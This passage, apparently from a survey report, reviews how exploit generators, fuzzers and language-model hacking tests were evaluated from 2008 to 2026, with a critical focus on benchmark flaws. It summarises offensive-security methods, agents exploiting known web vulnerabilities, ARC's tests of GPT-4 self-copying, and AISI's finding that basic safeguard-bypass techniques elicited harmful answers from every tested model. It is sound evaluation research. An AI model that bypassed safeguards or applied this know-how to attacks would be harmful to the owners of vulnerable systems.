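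ArcHeap, the tool that Yun and colleagues described in 2019, searched for more general techniques that exploit a memory allocator. Such a technique can work against any program that uses the allocator, provided the program has a suitable flaw and lets the attacker control its memory requests closely enough. Many allocators keep their own records right beside the memory they hand out, and an overflow that damages the records can make the allocator write to the wrong place or hand out the same memory twice. Hackers had been collecting these techniques by hand since at least 2001.

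ArcHeap adapted a fuzzer to look for new techniques. It generated random sequences of requests, releases and writes, with one type of memory error allowed in each. It kept a second copy of its own data and compared the two, rather than watching for crashes. An unexpected difference meant that the allocator had written somewhere it shouldn't. ArcHeap also checked whether pieces of memory overlapped. It then removed every step that made no difference, on average 84 per cent of all steps, which left a short program that a person could read.

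ArcHeap found five previously unknown techniques against the default Linux allocator, and others against eight of nine allocators from DARPA's contest programs. The ninth gave every object its own page of memory and kept no records beside it, which was safer but wasteful. Yun and colleagues compared ArcHeap directly with HeapHopper, an earlier tool based on symbolic execution, on four of the five new Linux techniques. Each tool had three 24-hour runs per technique, with no prior knowledge of the technique itself. ArcHeap succeeded in 11 of its 12 runs and HeapHopper in none. HeapHopper was at a disadvantage because its designers had built it to check known techniques, but the results do show that random search handled a large space of possible sequences much better.

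### Counts that could not be compared

By 2020 the field had plenty of impressive numbers, but they measured different things.

| System | Tested on | Result | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-based method (2008) | 5 Microsoft programs | 5 exploits | Breaking a safety rule, for example by causing a crash |
| AEG (2011) | 14 open-source programs | 16 exploits | Opening a shell |
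| Shrike (2018) | 30 problems in PHP | 21 layouts | Placing two pieces of memory side by side |
| ArcHeap (2019) | Linux's default allocator | 5 new techniques | Making the allocator misuse memory |

Shrike's 70 per cent cannot be used to rank it against AEG, because the systems started with different information and stopped at different points on the way to a complete attack. The researchers also chose most of the targets themselves, usually because they knew the software contained a suitable flaw.

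Bui and colleagues found the same problem across the field in a review, revised in 2026, of 67 studies from leading journals and conferences up to the end of 2024. Almost every study used its own set of test programs, and they name only two that reused another study's. Of the 51 studies that generated exploits, 35 produced only partial ones, often just the malicious input. Some studies never defined success clearly. Two studies attacked flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. One counted how often its exploits opened a shell, and the other relied on people to confirm that the flaw was exploitable.

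Rerunning the tools could solve this, but fewer than half of the studies had a publicly accessible tool when the reviewers checked in September 2026. The reviewers call for a shared set of test programs and a common definition of success. DARPA's 2016 final had both, because all seven systems faced the same programs and the same referee, but it used a simplified operating system.

### Language models try the same task

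*Good News for Script Kiddies* (Jin, Fu and Li, 2025) combined this line of research with the testing of language models. "Script kiddies" is slang for attackers who rely on tools they do not understand, and the worry was that a chatbot might let them write exploits without the expertise needed to use earlier exploit generators. The researchers took five exercises from SEED Labs, a public collection of security teaching material, each covering a well-known type of flaw, such as a buffer overflow. Because the models might have seen the solutions in training, the researchers also made a second version of each program with meaningless names for the variables and functions.

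The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and three small open-weight models, two of which had been modified not to refuse requests. A second copy of GPT-4o read each answer and suggested improvements, for up to 15 rounds. They then compared the final code with their own solutions and counted the mistakes that would stop it from working.

No model produced a working exploit for any of the renamed programs, although some may have succeeded on two of the originals. Refusals were rarely the reason. GPT-4o cooperated in 97 per cent of its responses, about as often as the models modified not to refuse, but Llama 3 cooperated in only 27 per cent. GPT-4o, the strongest model, typically made one or two mistakes per attempt. In one exercise, every model miscalculated a distance in memory. In two others, the attack works only by chance and needs repeating, but in most attempts the models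 ran it only once.

The drop after renaming suggests that the models had memorised some solutions, or that they relied on meaningful names to understand the code. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It was also very small, as the error counts imply that each model gave only one final answer for each version of an exercise. With one answer per exercise, a model that had a 20 per cent chance of solving each of five exercises would fail all five about a third of the time. While the study was under way, OpenAI and DeepSeek released stronger models trained to reason at length before answering, but the researchers did not test them.

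The language models were also at a disadvantage because they did not run the code, whereas AEG measured memory in the running program and tested each exploit before reporting it. The models received only written advice from another model, which had not run the code either.

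## How fuzzers were compared, 2016 to 2024

Fuzzing research, like exploit research, lacked shared test programs and a common definition of success. The problem drew more attention in fuzzing because a paper on a new fuzzer normally has to show that the new fuzzer beats an older one, and many of those comparisons turned out to be unsound.

Most fuzzers start from one or more sample inputs, called seeds. The fuzzer picks one, changes it at random and runs the program on the result. It keeps the changed input if the program did something new, usually running code that no earlier input had reached. It repeats this for hours or days. The amount of code it reaches is its coverage.

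### Two fuzzers, compared five ways

Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, examined 32 papers published since 2012 and found problems with the experiments in every one. To see whether the problems mattered, they used more than 50,000 hours of processor time to compare AFL, the baseline in 14 of the 32 papers, with AFLFast, a version of AFL that uses a different method to choose which input to change next. They generally ran each fuzzer at least 30 times in each set-up, for 24 hours a run.

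The figures below are counts of inputs that crashed nm, a small tool that lists the names inside a compiled program. The counts exclude inputs that AFL classified as duplicates.

| How the fuzzers were compared | AFL | AFLFast |
|---|---|---|
| One run each, starting from an empty file | just over 1,200 | about 800 |
| Median of the runs, starting from an empty file | 448 | 1,239 |
| Median, starting from one small valid file | 23 | 24 |
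| Median after 6 hours, starting from three valid files | 0 | 4 |
| Median after 24 hours, starting from the same three files | 14 | 8 |

A single run of each fuzzer could have shown AFL ahead by 50%, even though AFLFast's typical result was nearly three times AFL's. Seventeen of the 32 papers did not report the number of runs, and Klees and colleagues assumed that these papers used only one. AFLFast's lead disappeared when the fuzzers started from a valid file instead of an empty one. With three valid files, AFLFast was ahead at six hours and behind at 24, and both differences were statistically significant. Eleven of the papers used time limits shorter than five or six hours.

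The results also depended on which programs were tested. Starting from an empty file, AFLFast clearly beat AFL on nm and the two other programs in which its creators had originally found crashes. It had no statistically significant advantage on two image and video programs taken from other papers.

### Nine bugs behind 57,142 crashes

Counting crashes is a poor way to measure a fuzzer because one bug can cause many crashes. If a museum's badge printer crashes on any sufficiently long name, for example, a fuzzer might produce thousands of crashes from one missing length check. Researchers knew this and tried to remove duplicates automatically, but the usual methods worked badly.

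AFL counts a crash as new if the program took a step from one piece of code to another that it hadn't taken in any earlier crash, or skipped a step it had taken in all of them. Suppose the badge program checks whether the visitor is an adult or a child before it copies the name. A long name crashes it either way, but the program takes a different route through the code for adults than for children, so AFL counts two crashes for one flaw.

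Klees and colleagues measured the effect on cxxfilt, a program that turns the garbled function names produced by compilers back into readable ones. AFL and AFLFast had found 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL's rule counted as distinct. Developers had kept fixing cxxfilt for years after the tested version, so the researchers built 812 versions, one for each relevant change to the code, and ran every input on every version. If an input stopped causing an error after a change, that change had probably fixed the flaw behind it. The researchers then read each such change to check that it was a single fix, and split up one that combined five.

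Nine fixes accounted for all but about a hundred of the inputs. Three of the nine bugs caused 98 per cent of the crashes, while another caused only two crashes. Every run found the same three common bugs, and no run found all nine. AFLFast produced far more "unique" crashes than AFL but found only slightly more bugs per run, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

Another common method groups crashes by the last few functions that were active when the program failed. It did much better, but still produced 595 groups, or 66 for every bug. About 16 per cent of the groups also mixed crashes from different bugs, so a researcher who kept one input from each group could have thrown away the only evidence of a rare flaw.

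This result comes from one program, and Klees and colleagues leave open whether others behave the same way. They also accept that their own comparisons on nm might look less dramatic if they had counted bugs rather than crashes. But an error this large leaves little reason to trust a ranking of fuzzers by crashes.

### Bugs with known answers

Counting bugs is much easier if the testers already know where they are. *LAVA* (Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, 2016) described a way to insert bugs automatically. The system runs a program on a sample input and tracks each byte to find those that the program reads but barely uses, such as a spare field in a file header. It then edits source code that runs later, so that the program reads or writes outside its memory if those bytes equal a particular number. Ordinary inputs almost never contain that number, and each bug comes with an input that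 triggers it.

The researchers put 2,265 such bugs into four small Linux programs, a collection known as LAVA-M. A fuzzer and a tool based on symbolic execution, given five hours per program, together found 41 of the bugs, just under 2 per cent. That seemed to leave plenty of room to measure improvement.

LAVA-M was a convincing benchmark for less than two years. One of LAVA's creators, who blogs as moyix (2018), showed in *Of Bugs and Baselines* that ordinary AFL could find nearly all the bugs in three of the four programs within an hour. Most of the trigger numbers were in the compiled program, so a simple script could collect them and give AFL a list of values to try. The fourth program had 2,136 of the bugs, and with a few more simple tricks AFL found over 80 per cent of them in 24 hours. Only one published tool had done better than AFL with its list, so high scores on LAVA-M had mainly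 shown that a tool could guess LAVA's trigger numbers. As moyix admits, the AFL results came from single runs, but they were so lopsided that this hardly matters.

Later versions of LAVA used more complicated triggers. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2021), Bundt, Fasano and colleagues ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs with inserted bugs, using more than 80 years of processor time. The fuzzers found many of the inserted bugs, including all of those in several programs, but none of the 50 publicly reported accidental vulnerabilities that three of the programs also contained. One likely reason is that LAVA normally inserts bugs only in code that its sample input has already run, which keeps them close to the paths that fuzzers explore first. The bugs with more complicated triggers were harder to find than LAVA's earlier ones, but still significantly easier than real ones.

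The programs from DARPA's 2016 contest were another ready-made collection, with a wider variety of flaws, all written by people. Critics objected that the programs were small. Klees and colleagues put the average at only 1,774 lines of code, and many of the programs interacted with users through simple text commands. Papers also tested on different subsets, in one case only 17 of the 296 programs, so their scores were hard to compare.

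*Magma* instead used 118 real bugs that developers had already fixed in seven widely used programs, and undid the fixes by hand in the latest versions. This manual work, based on bug reports, was needed because the flaw was often spread over several parts of the code. *Magma* also placed a small detector beside each bug to distinguish between reaching the bug, triggering it and detecting it, which a crash count does not separate. For the badge printer, a fuzzer would reach the bug when the program ran the copying step, trigger it by supplying a name longer than 20 letters, and detect it only if it registered that something had gone wrong. A name of 21 letters might overwrite one unimportant byte, triggering the bug without the fuzzer detecting it.

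Magma's detectors had to avoid helping the fuzzers. A detector written as an ordinary "if" would add a new branch to the program, and a fuzzer that looks for new branches would be guided towards it. The detectors therefore do the same arithmetic every time and record the result. They also stop recording after the first bug triggers, because the program's behaviour after that point is not reliable evidence.

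Magma's creators acknowledge that changes to the surrounding code can make a reinserted bug impossible to trigger, and that developers can tune a fuzzer to any fixed set of programs. The remedy for both is to keep updating the benchmark, which takes work. Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026) report in *The Impact of Magma* that by the time of the 2025 update, 57 of its 138 bugs no longer fitted the current code. They repaired most of these and dropped 11. In 24-hour tests of the repaired benchmark, three fuzzers together reached 77 of the 127 bugs but triggered only 43. For the other 34, the fuzzers reached the flawed code but never supplied the values that would make it fail.

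### Coverage and bugs

Those 34 cases matter for the other way of comparing fuzzers, which is to measure coverage instead of looking for bugs. Coverage is useful because every program yields a figure, even if no fuzzer finds a bug in it, and nobody has to sort through crashes. Google used it as the main measure in FuzzBench, a free service that Metzman, Arya and Szekeres (2020) announced in a blog post, *FuzzBench*. Researchers could submit a fuzzer and have Google run the comparison. There was demand for this, since a later paper on the service, *FuzzBench* (2021), counted more than 120 papers on fuzzing in 2020 alone.

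A fuzzer cannot trigger a bug in code it never runs, so more coverage should mean more bugs found. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) tested this in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* by running ten fuzzers on 24 programs, for 23 hours a run. Coverage and bugs found were very strongly correlated. But benchmarks are meant to show which fuzzer is better, and the two measures did not strongly agree on that.

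Both findings can be true at once, as some invented figures show.

| Fuzzer | Branches covered | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 2 |
| B | 20,000 | 5 |
| C | 30,000 | 9 |
| D | 30,500 | 8 |
| E | 31,000 | 7 |

The correlation here is 0.96, where 1 would be perfect. Yet E ranks first on coverage and third on bugs, while C ranks third on coverage and first on bugs. Coverage easily separates weak fuzzers from strong ones, but new fuzzers usually compete with the strong ones, where the differences are small. Some of the disagreement may also come from the bug counts, which are so low that one lucky find could change the order. The time limit mattered again, since results after one hour did not strongly agree with results after 23 hours.

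So neither measure is clearly the right one. Coverage helps spot a fuzzer that has stalled, but a coverage lead of 1 or 2 per cent barely helps predict which of two good fuzzers will find more vulnerabilities.

### What had changed by 2024

By 2024 researchers had clear advice and several benchmarks. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues checked how far researchers had used them in *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (2024). They found 289 fuzzing papers published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2023 and reviewed a random 150 in detail.

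Sixty-one per cent of the papers used no benchmark. The most popular benchmark was LAVA-M, which 26 papers used, compared with 15 for FuzzBench and six for Magma. The papers tested 753 different programs, 576 of which appeared in only one paper. Sixty-three per cent of the papers used no statistical test, and 55 per cent had at least one experiment with fewer than ten runs.

Some of the papers that did use a statistical test had too few runs for it to show a significant difference. The usual test uses only the order of the results. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in two of those, every result in one group is higher than every result in the other. So if two equally good fuzzers were run three times each, one would win every comparison 10 per cent of the time. The usual threshold for significance is 5 per cent, so three runs per fuzzer can never give a significant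 result, however large the gap.

Many papers also reported newly found vulnerabilities, usually by counting CVEs, the public identifiers given to vulnerabilities. The reviewers traced 339 CVEs from 35 papers and could confirm that developers had fixed or acknowledged only a little over 40 per cent. About a quarter were not yet public, so some of those may be genuine. Maintainers had ignored 20 per cent, some of which were in long-abandoned projects, and 11 per cent were invalid. In one case, six CVEs referred to the same bug.

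The reviewers then tried to reproduce results from eight papers and could not fully confirm the claims of any.

| Fuzzer | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| MemLock | It found the claimed crashes in one program only under an artificially low memory limit, which the paper did not mention |
| SoFi | Crucial code was missing, and developers had rejected all seven vulnerabilities claimed in major browser engines |
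| DARWIN | It had the best coverage on 4 of 18 programs, not 15 of 19 |
| FuzzJIT | It covered 2 to 12 per cent less code than its rival, not 16 to 33 per cent more |
| EcoFuzz | It found more "paths" through programs, but no more code by the standard measure |
| PolyFuzz | The published files included 58 seeds for it and 39 for its rival, though its creators said both had used the same ones |
| Firm-AFL | It ran on only 8 of 11 targets, with mixed results |
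| FishFuzz | On one program, its lead shrank from 8.4 to 1.7 per cent under a neutral measure of coverage |

All eight papers failed, but the reviewers had picked them partly because something about the experiments had caught their attention. The table therefore shows how comparisons go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

DARWIN's paper had won an award, and the fuzzer did slightly better than AFL overall. Its new idea was to learn which kinds of random change to an input worked best and use those more often. When Schloegel and colleagues replaced the learning with a random choice and left everything else alone, they found no significant difference. The small improvement over AFL was probably real, but they could not show that the learning had caused it.

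### Rules for a fair comparison

The advice in the two reviews comes down to a few rules that anyone can check against a published test:

1. The testers know which flaws the programs contain, so they can count misses as well as finds.
2. Each system gets at least ten runs, and a statistical test shows whether the difference could be luck.
3. Each system gets the same time, computing power and starting inputs, and the rivals are up-to-date versions.
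4. The score counts distinct flaws and not crashes. Newly found flaws count only if the software's maintainers confirm them.

Tests of language models have followed these rules unevenly. CTF flags satisfy the first and fourth, because each task has one known answer and solving it twice earns no extra credit. Tests have been less consistent about repeating runs. The joint exercise by the UK, Australia and the EU reached ten attempts per task, but several others used five or fewer. Three attempts at each of a hundred tasks give a steadier average than three runs on one program, but they give little information about any single task.

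An equal budget can still mislead if it is too small, whether it is six hours of fuzzing nm or a tight token limit.

For tests of language models, the equivalent of the LAVA-M problem is leaked solutions. Using old, real bugs makes a test more realistic, but it also makes the answers more likely to be in a model's training data. Bundt and colleagues point out that real bugs can also favour the methods that first found them. The same concern applies to CyberGym, a later language-model test built from bugs that fuzzers had found.

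## The first tests of language models, 2023 to mid-2024

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a report on its risks, the *GPT-4 System Card*. The report based its description of the model's hacking ability on the judgement of people who had tried it, and gave no score for it. From August 2022, OpenAI recruited more than 50 experts in fields ranging from chemistry to law. The cybersecurity experts among them examined whether GPT-4 could help somebody find and exploit vulnerabilities.

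The experts found that GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code fitted into its context window, the amount of text it could take in at once, but it did poorly at turning them into exploits. They also tried it on social engineering, or tricking people into giving up passwords or access. GPT-4 struggled to list targets accurately and to use recent information to make phishing messages more effective. It did write realistic messages when given the right background on a target, and one expert used it to draft emails to a company's employees. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 might make some steps of an attack cheaper, but that it was no better than existing tools at scouting, exploiting or moving through a network, and worse than them at finding new vulnerabilities.

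Comparing GPT-4 with existing tools was a good idea, though the CTF tests that followed didn't do it. But the GPT-4 system card does not report how many cybersecurity experts took part, what they tried or how often it worked, so nobody could repeat the exercise on a later model and compare the results. Separately, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, ran GPT-4 as a simple agent that could execute code. One task was a phishing attack on a particular person. The center mainly wanted to know whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. It found the model ineffective at both, but the center never had access to the final version.

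OpenAI's conclusion about exploits is no longer true of the best models. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had built eight working exploits by itself from 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser.

### Contests for students

Some of the first scores came from *InterCode* (2023), a benchmark for models that write code and run it. It included 100 tasks from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students, and gave the model a command line and the files for each task. GPT-4 solved 40. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) lists the results by category. GPT-4 solved 20 of the 33 tasks on general skills, but only four of the 19 on cryptography and none of the four on exploiting compiled programs.

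Google tested its first Gemini models on CTF tasks too. *Gemini* (2023) reports that the stronger models could solve various entry-level tasks from a command line, but that all the models struggled with longer exploration and planning. Google DeepMind published figures in March 2024, in a paper on dangerous capabilities. Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 InterCode tasks, according to Turtayev and colleagues. DeepMind also found that its agents often had the right next action among their options but did not rank it first, which suggests that a few more attempts would have raised the score.

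The British institute, then called the AI Safety Institute (AISI), published its first technical results in May 2024. AISI (2024) tested five models in public use and identified them only by colours such as Red and Purple. It used 83 picoCTF tasks and 12 from CSAW, a contest for university students. A model passed a task if it succeeded in any of three attempts. AISI's experts also wrote ten private tasks, whose solutions could not have been in the training data. The models did about as well on these as on the public ones, so leaked solutions probably did not explain the results, although ten tasks were too few to reveal anything but a large effect.

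OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) described a larger test with 172 tasks at three levels. GPT-4o had ten attempts at each task, and in each attempt it could use the tools of Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing, for up to 30 rounds.

| Test | Model | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode, 2023 | GPT-4 | 100 high-school | 40 |
| Google DeepMind, March 2024 | Gemini 1.0 | 81 from InterCode | 24 |
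| AISI, May 2024 | Five unnamed models | 83 high-school, 12 university | Best models: over half of the high-school tasks, and some reverse engineering at university level |
| OpenAI, August 2024 | GPT-4o | 172 at three levels | 19% of high-school, 0% of university and 1% of professional tasks |

GPT-4o's 19 per cent on OpenAI's high-school tasks was well below AISI's figure, probably because OpenAI's tasks were harder. OpenAI explained in a later model card that most of these tasks required at least two linked exploitation steps and could not be solved by copying a textbook example. GPT-4o often began with a reasonable strategy and corrected mistakes in its code, but it often did not switch when that strategy failed. It also sometimes printed files so large that they filled its context window. OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity risk as low.

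These tests were soon outdated. A year later, OpenAI had stopped reporting results on high-school tasks because they were too easy to reveal anything about risk (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). Google found a significant increase in cyber uplift over its earlier models, though not enough to reach the critical level it had defined (*Gemini 2.5*, 2025). AISI had to keep building harder tests, and by April 2026 it was reporting large gains on simulated multi-step attacks (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*).

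### The case for little uplift

In January 2024 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a forecast for the following two years. It drew on classified intelligence, industry knowledge and academic work, and reported no tests of models. The forecast estimated how much AI would help three groups of attackers at each stage of an attack. On its scale, plain "uplift" ranks above "moderate uplift".

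| Stage | Highly capable states | Other capable states, their commercial suppliers and organised criminals | Less-skilled hackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Social engineering and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
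| Moving through a network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

NCSC expected AI to give attackers little help with the more technical parts of an attack, which are the parts that CTF tasks and cyber ranges try to measure. But it thought AI would "almost certainly" increase the number and impact of attacks overall, mainly through better phishing and faster analysis of stolen data. It expected exploit development to keep depending on human expertise, and thought any limited help would probably go to attackers who were already capable. NCSC also noted that attackers were exploiting software increasingly soon after a patch came out, and expected AI to speed this up by finding unpatched machines faster.

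In its forecast, NCSC assumed there would be no significant breakthrough in AI. It warned that a breakthrough could matter a great deal for malware and zero-day exploits, and advised keeping the assumption under review. In its next assessment, covering the period to 2027, NCSC expected AI tools to enable a wider range of attackers to break into systems.

Evidence from real attackers seemed consistent with this. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft reported that five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used OpenAI's models, mostly for research, translation, drafting text and routine coding. OpenAI judged that the models gave such groups only limited extra help. Dark Reading's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories* (2024) similarly reported that, up to that April, attackers had used language models for phishing emails, some basic malware and supporting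 tasks. These reports help show what attackers were doing, but they cover only detected activity, and attackers may not have discovered the best way to use a new tool.

AISI reported in May that public models could solve simple CTF tasks but struggled with university-level ones. These results are often grouped with the judgements above, but AISI called them a snapshot, warned that models might perform differently in real use, and said its work gave no assurance that any model was "safe" or "unsafe".

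### Thirteen flaws out of 15

Two papers from a group at the University of Illinois suggested the opposite. In the first, from February 2024, a GPT-4 agent exploited 73.3 per cent of the vulnerabilities on a set of test websites, according to Siebel School's *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites*. That was 11 of 15, counting a vulnerability as exploited if at least one of five attempts succeeded. The researchers also tried the agent on about 50 live websites, chosen because they looked old and poorly maintained. The agent found one flaw, on a site that held no personal information.

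The security specialist Chris Rohlf (2024) objected in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* that the researchers had not compared their agent with standard tools that had automated the same attacks for years. They also had not released their prompts or details of the test websites, so readers could not tell how hard the tasks were.

The second paper, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), moved the tests to real software. The researchers collected 15 known, or "one-day", vulnerabilities in open-source programs, mostly websites and web tools, and reproduced each one on an isolated machine. Their agent took only 91 lines of code, plus a prompt that encouraged it to be creative and keep trying. The agent could run commands, edit files, browse websites and search the web.

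GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87 per cent) in at least one of five attempts when given the public description of each. It succeeded in 40 per cent of individual attempts. GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models exploited none. Two vulnerability scanners found none either, but this is a weak comparison because the scanners could not exploit flaws on their own and the researchers could not run them on several of the 15. Fang and colleagues estimated that a successful exploit cost $8.80, compared with $25 for half an hour of an expert's time, and described these as rough figures.

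Without the descriptions, GPT-4 identified the correct flaw in five of the 15 cases and exploited only one. Fang and colleagues concluded that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it. But if finding the flaw had been the only obstacle, GPT-4 should have exploited most of the five it identified. The descriptions, or web pages the agent could find using them, probably helped with the exploits as well.

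Rohlf's second post, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), offers an explanation. Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them only a few lines long. The official US vulnerability database linked to them, and that link was often the top search result, so an agent with web search could have looked them up. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contained.

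Rohlf also criticised the sample. Researchers and companies report thousands of vulnerabilities each year, and Fang and colleagues had to choose ones in open-source software that they could reproduce. Rohlf suspected that this had favoured simple flaws. Even if the 15 had been chosen at random, 13 successes would be consistent with a true success rate of about 60 to 98 per cent. Dark Reading nevertheless wrote that GPT-4 agents could exploit "most public vulnerabilities affecting real-world systems".

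The paper contains partial answers to these criticisms. Fang and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had asked them not to publish the prompts, which they would supply on request. Rohlf thought publication would have put nobody at risk, since attackers probably had similar tools already. To show that GPT-4 had not simply memorised solutions, the researchers pointed out that 11 of the 15 flaws became public after its training data ended, and that GPT-4 exploited nine of those. This is a good answer to the worry about training data, but it doesn't address web search. The paper reports no run in which the agent had the descriptions but not web search, which would be the obvious check.

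Daniel Kang, one of the researchers, told Dark Reading that the agents could not yet do anything "an expert human couldn't do". In the group's next paper, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, first released in June 2024, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues also acknowledged that single agents did poorly on flaws they did not know about in advance. The researchers thought the agents had trouble planning far ahead and exploring many possible flaws, so they tried having several agents work together.

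The 13 successes are therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 could write exploits, but better evidence that it could turn public information into a working attack. Either ability would give owners of unpatched websites reason to worry. Rohlf accepted that the second was a legitimate demonstration of GPT-4's value for automation.

### What low scores could hide

The argument for little uplift was roughly that models scored low on hacking tests, so they could not do the work, and so people would gain little from using them. Low scores support the claim that models could not do the work only if the tests brought out most of what the models could do.

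In December 2024, Turtayev and colleagues returned to InterCode's easy tasks with models that OpenAI had already released. They dropped 15 tasks that no longer worked or that needed vision or unavailable web pages. They started with the benchmark's basic agent, which could take ten actions per task and saw only its last five commands, with the output of each cut to 500 characters. GPT-4 solved 40 of the remaining 85 tasks with one attempt at each and 53 with ten. GPT-4o solved 26 with one attempt and 43 with ten.

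They then improved the agent. They let it see all its earlier commands, installed more tools, allowed it 30 turns, had it write out its reasoning before each action and added a planning step. With five attempts per task, the new agent solved 81 of the 85, or 95 per cent. GPT-4o chose all the actions, and a newer model, o1-preview, did the planning. When GPT-4o did the planning too, the agent still solved 79, so the newer model explained little of the improvement.

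No single change explained the improvement either. The model solved two to eight fewer tasks when the researchers undid any one of the changes they tested separately. A developer who tried one or two of them and saw little benefit might easily have concluded that the model had reached its limit. Google's Naptime project had already raised scores on Meta's tests in a similar way that June, and Fang and colleagues suspected that weaker prompts explained most of the gap between their results and DeepMind's.

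Some of the 95 per cent may have come from leaked answers. An earlier agent based on GPT-3.5 had occasionally submitted flags that belonged to other tasks. When the researchers asked an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right, seven of them within two turns. Without those nine tasks, the final agent would still have solved at least 72 of 76, or 95 per cent. But a model could also have seen a solution without remembering the flag, and Turtayev and colleagues say they could not rule this out.

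All the hidden ability that they found was at high-school level, and it is much less clear that the models had any on harder tasks. GPT-4o solved none of OpenAI's university-level tasks, despite having ten attempts at each, 30 rounds of tool use and a professional toolkit. With a 5 per cent chance of success on each attempt, it should have solved about 40 per cent of them. Its real chance with that agent must have been close to zero on nearly every task, so more attempts would hardly have helped. AISI had also given its models specialised CTF software for the harder tasks. The models were probably weak at these tasks, though a better agent might have solved a few.

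Even an accurate test of a model working alone does not show how much it helps a person. GPT-4o often failed because it did not change strategy, and a person could have told it to. In an interview with Gregory (2024), Shanchieh Yang of the Rochester Institute of Technology called language models a "co-pilot for hacking" that needs human instruction. Yang also thought they had become good at guiding a person through an exploit by recommending tools, giving commands and laying out the steps. None of the CTF tests in this period paired a person with a model, although Meta ran a study with human participants in 2024.

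The same gap affects high scores. Rohlf warned against confusing what AI can do with what only AI can do. An agent that exploits 13 known flaws gives little help to someone who could have used the public exploits just as easily, but perhaps a lot to someone who could not. Rohlf also claimed that defenders gained far more from language models than attackers did, but offered no measurements to support this.

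The evidence that language models would give hackers little help was strongest for difficult technical work, and it applied only to the models of the time. If those models improved, safeguards would offer little protection. AISI found that basic techniques for bypassing safeguards, though not designed specifically for hacking requests, got every model it tested this way to answer almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts.

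## Meta's CyberSecEval, versions 1 to 4

CyberSecEval is a series of security tests for language models that Meta, the developer of the Llama models, first released in December 2023. Anyone can download and run most of it. The review *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) calls it the longest-running suite of its kind. Meta kept adding tests under the same name, and the tests measure quite different things.

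| Version | Test | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (December 2023) | Insecure code suggestions | Safety of the code a model writes |
| 1 | Requests to help with attacks | Willingness |
| 2 (April 2024) | Prompt injection | Resistance to manipulation |
| 2 | Abuse of a code interpreter | Willingness |
| 2 | False refusals | Unwillingness to do harmless work |
| 2 | Exploitation puzzles | Ability to attack |
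| 3 (July 2024) | Phishing and autonomous attacks | Ability to attack |
| 3 | Study with 62 volunteers | Uplift |
| 4 (2025) | AutoPatchBench and CyberSOCEval | Ability to defend |

A good or bad result "on CyberSecEval" therefore means little unless one knows which test produced it.

### Version 1: insecure code and willing helpers

The first test in version 1 measured how often a model suggests insecure code to a programmer. For *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) wrote 189 rules to recognise 50 insecure practices, such as copying text into memory without checking its length. They searched open-source software for examples. For each one, they gave the model either the ten lines before the insecure code or a description of what the code should do, and asked it to write the code. They then used the same rules to check the model's code.

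The seven models tested wrote insecure code 30 per cent of the time on average. The rate in everyday programming is probably lower, because every test began at a place where a human programmer had written something insecure. In a manual check, 96 per cent of the answers the rules flagged were insecure, but the rules missed about a fifth of the insecure answers.

Models that were better at coding seemed to write less secure code, and Bhatt and colleagues suggested that these models had learned insecure practices more thoroughly from their training data. But they measured code quality by how closely an answer resembled the original code, which contained the insecure practice. A model that reproduced the flaw would score higher on quality and lower on security, so the measurements may have created part of the pattern.

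The other test in version 1 consisted of 1,000 requests for help with attacks, 100 for each of ten categories in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Each model answered every request three times. A program looked for refusals, and two other language models assessed whether the remaining answers would help an attacker. The models complied with just over half of the requests (the paper gives both 52 and 53 per cent). They complied more often with requests about scouting a network, which can be innocent, than with requests about hiding from defenders.

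This test mainly measured whether models would comply, but ability affected the result too. A useless answer counted as harmless, so a model could appear safe because it was too weak to write the code. Bhatt and colleagues thought this might partly explain why Meta's specialised coding models complied more often than its general ones.

### Version 2: the cost of refusing

By April 2024, average compliance with the attack requests had fallen to 28 per cent in a newer set of models. The fall was not clearly an improvement, because many of the requests could have come from defenders, who also need to scan networks and study attacks. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) therefore added a false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses because it mistakes them for harmful ones.

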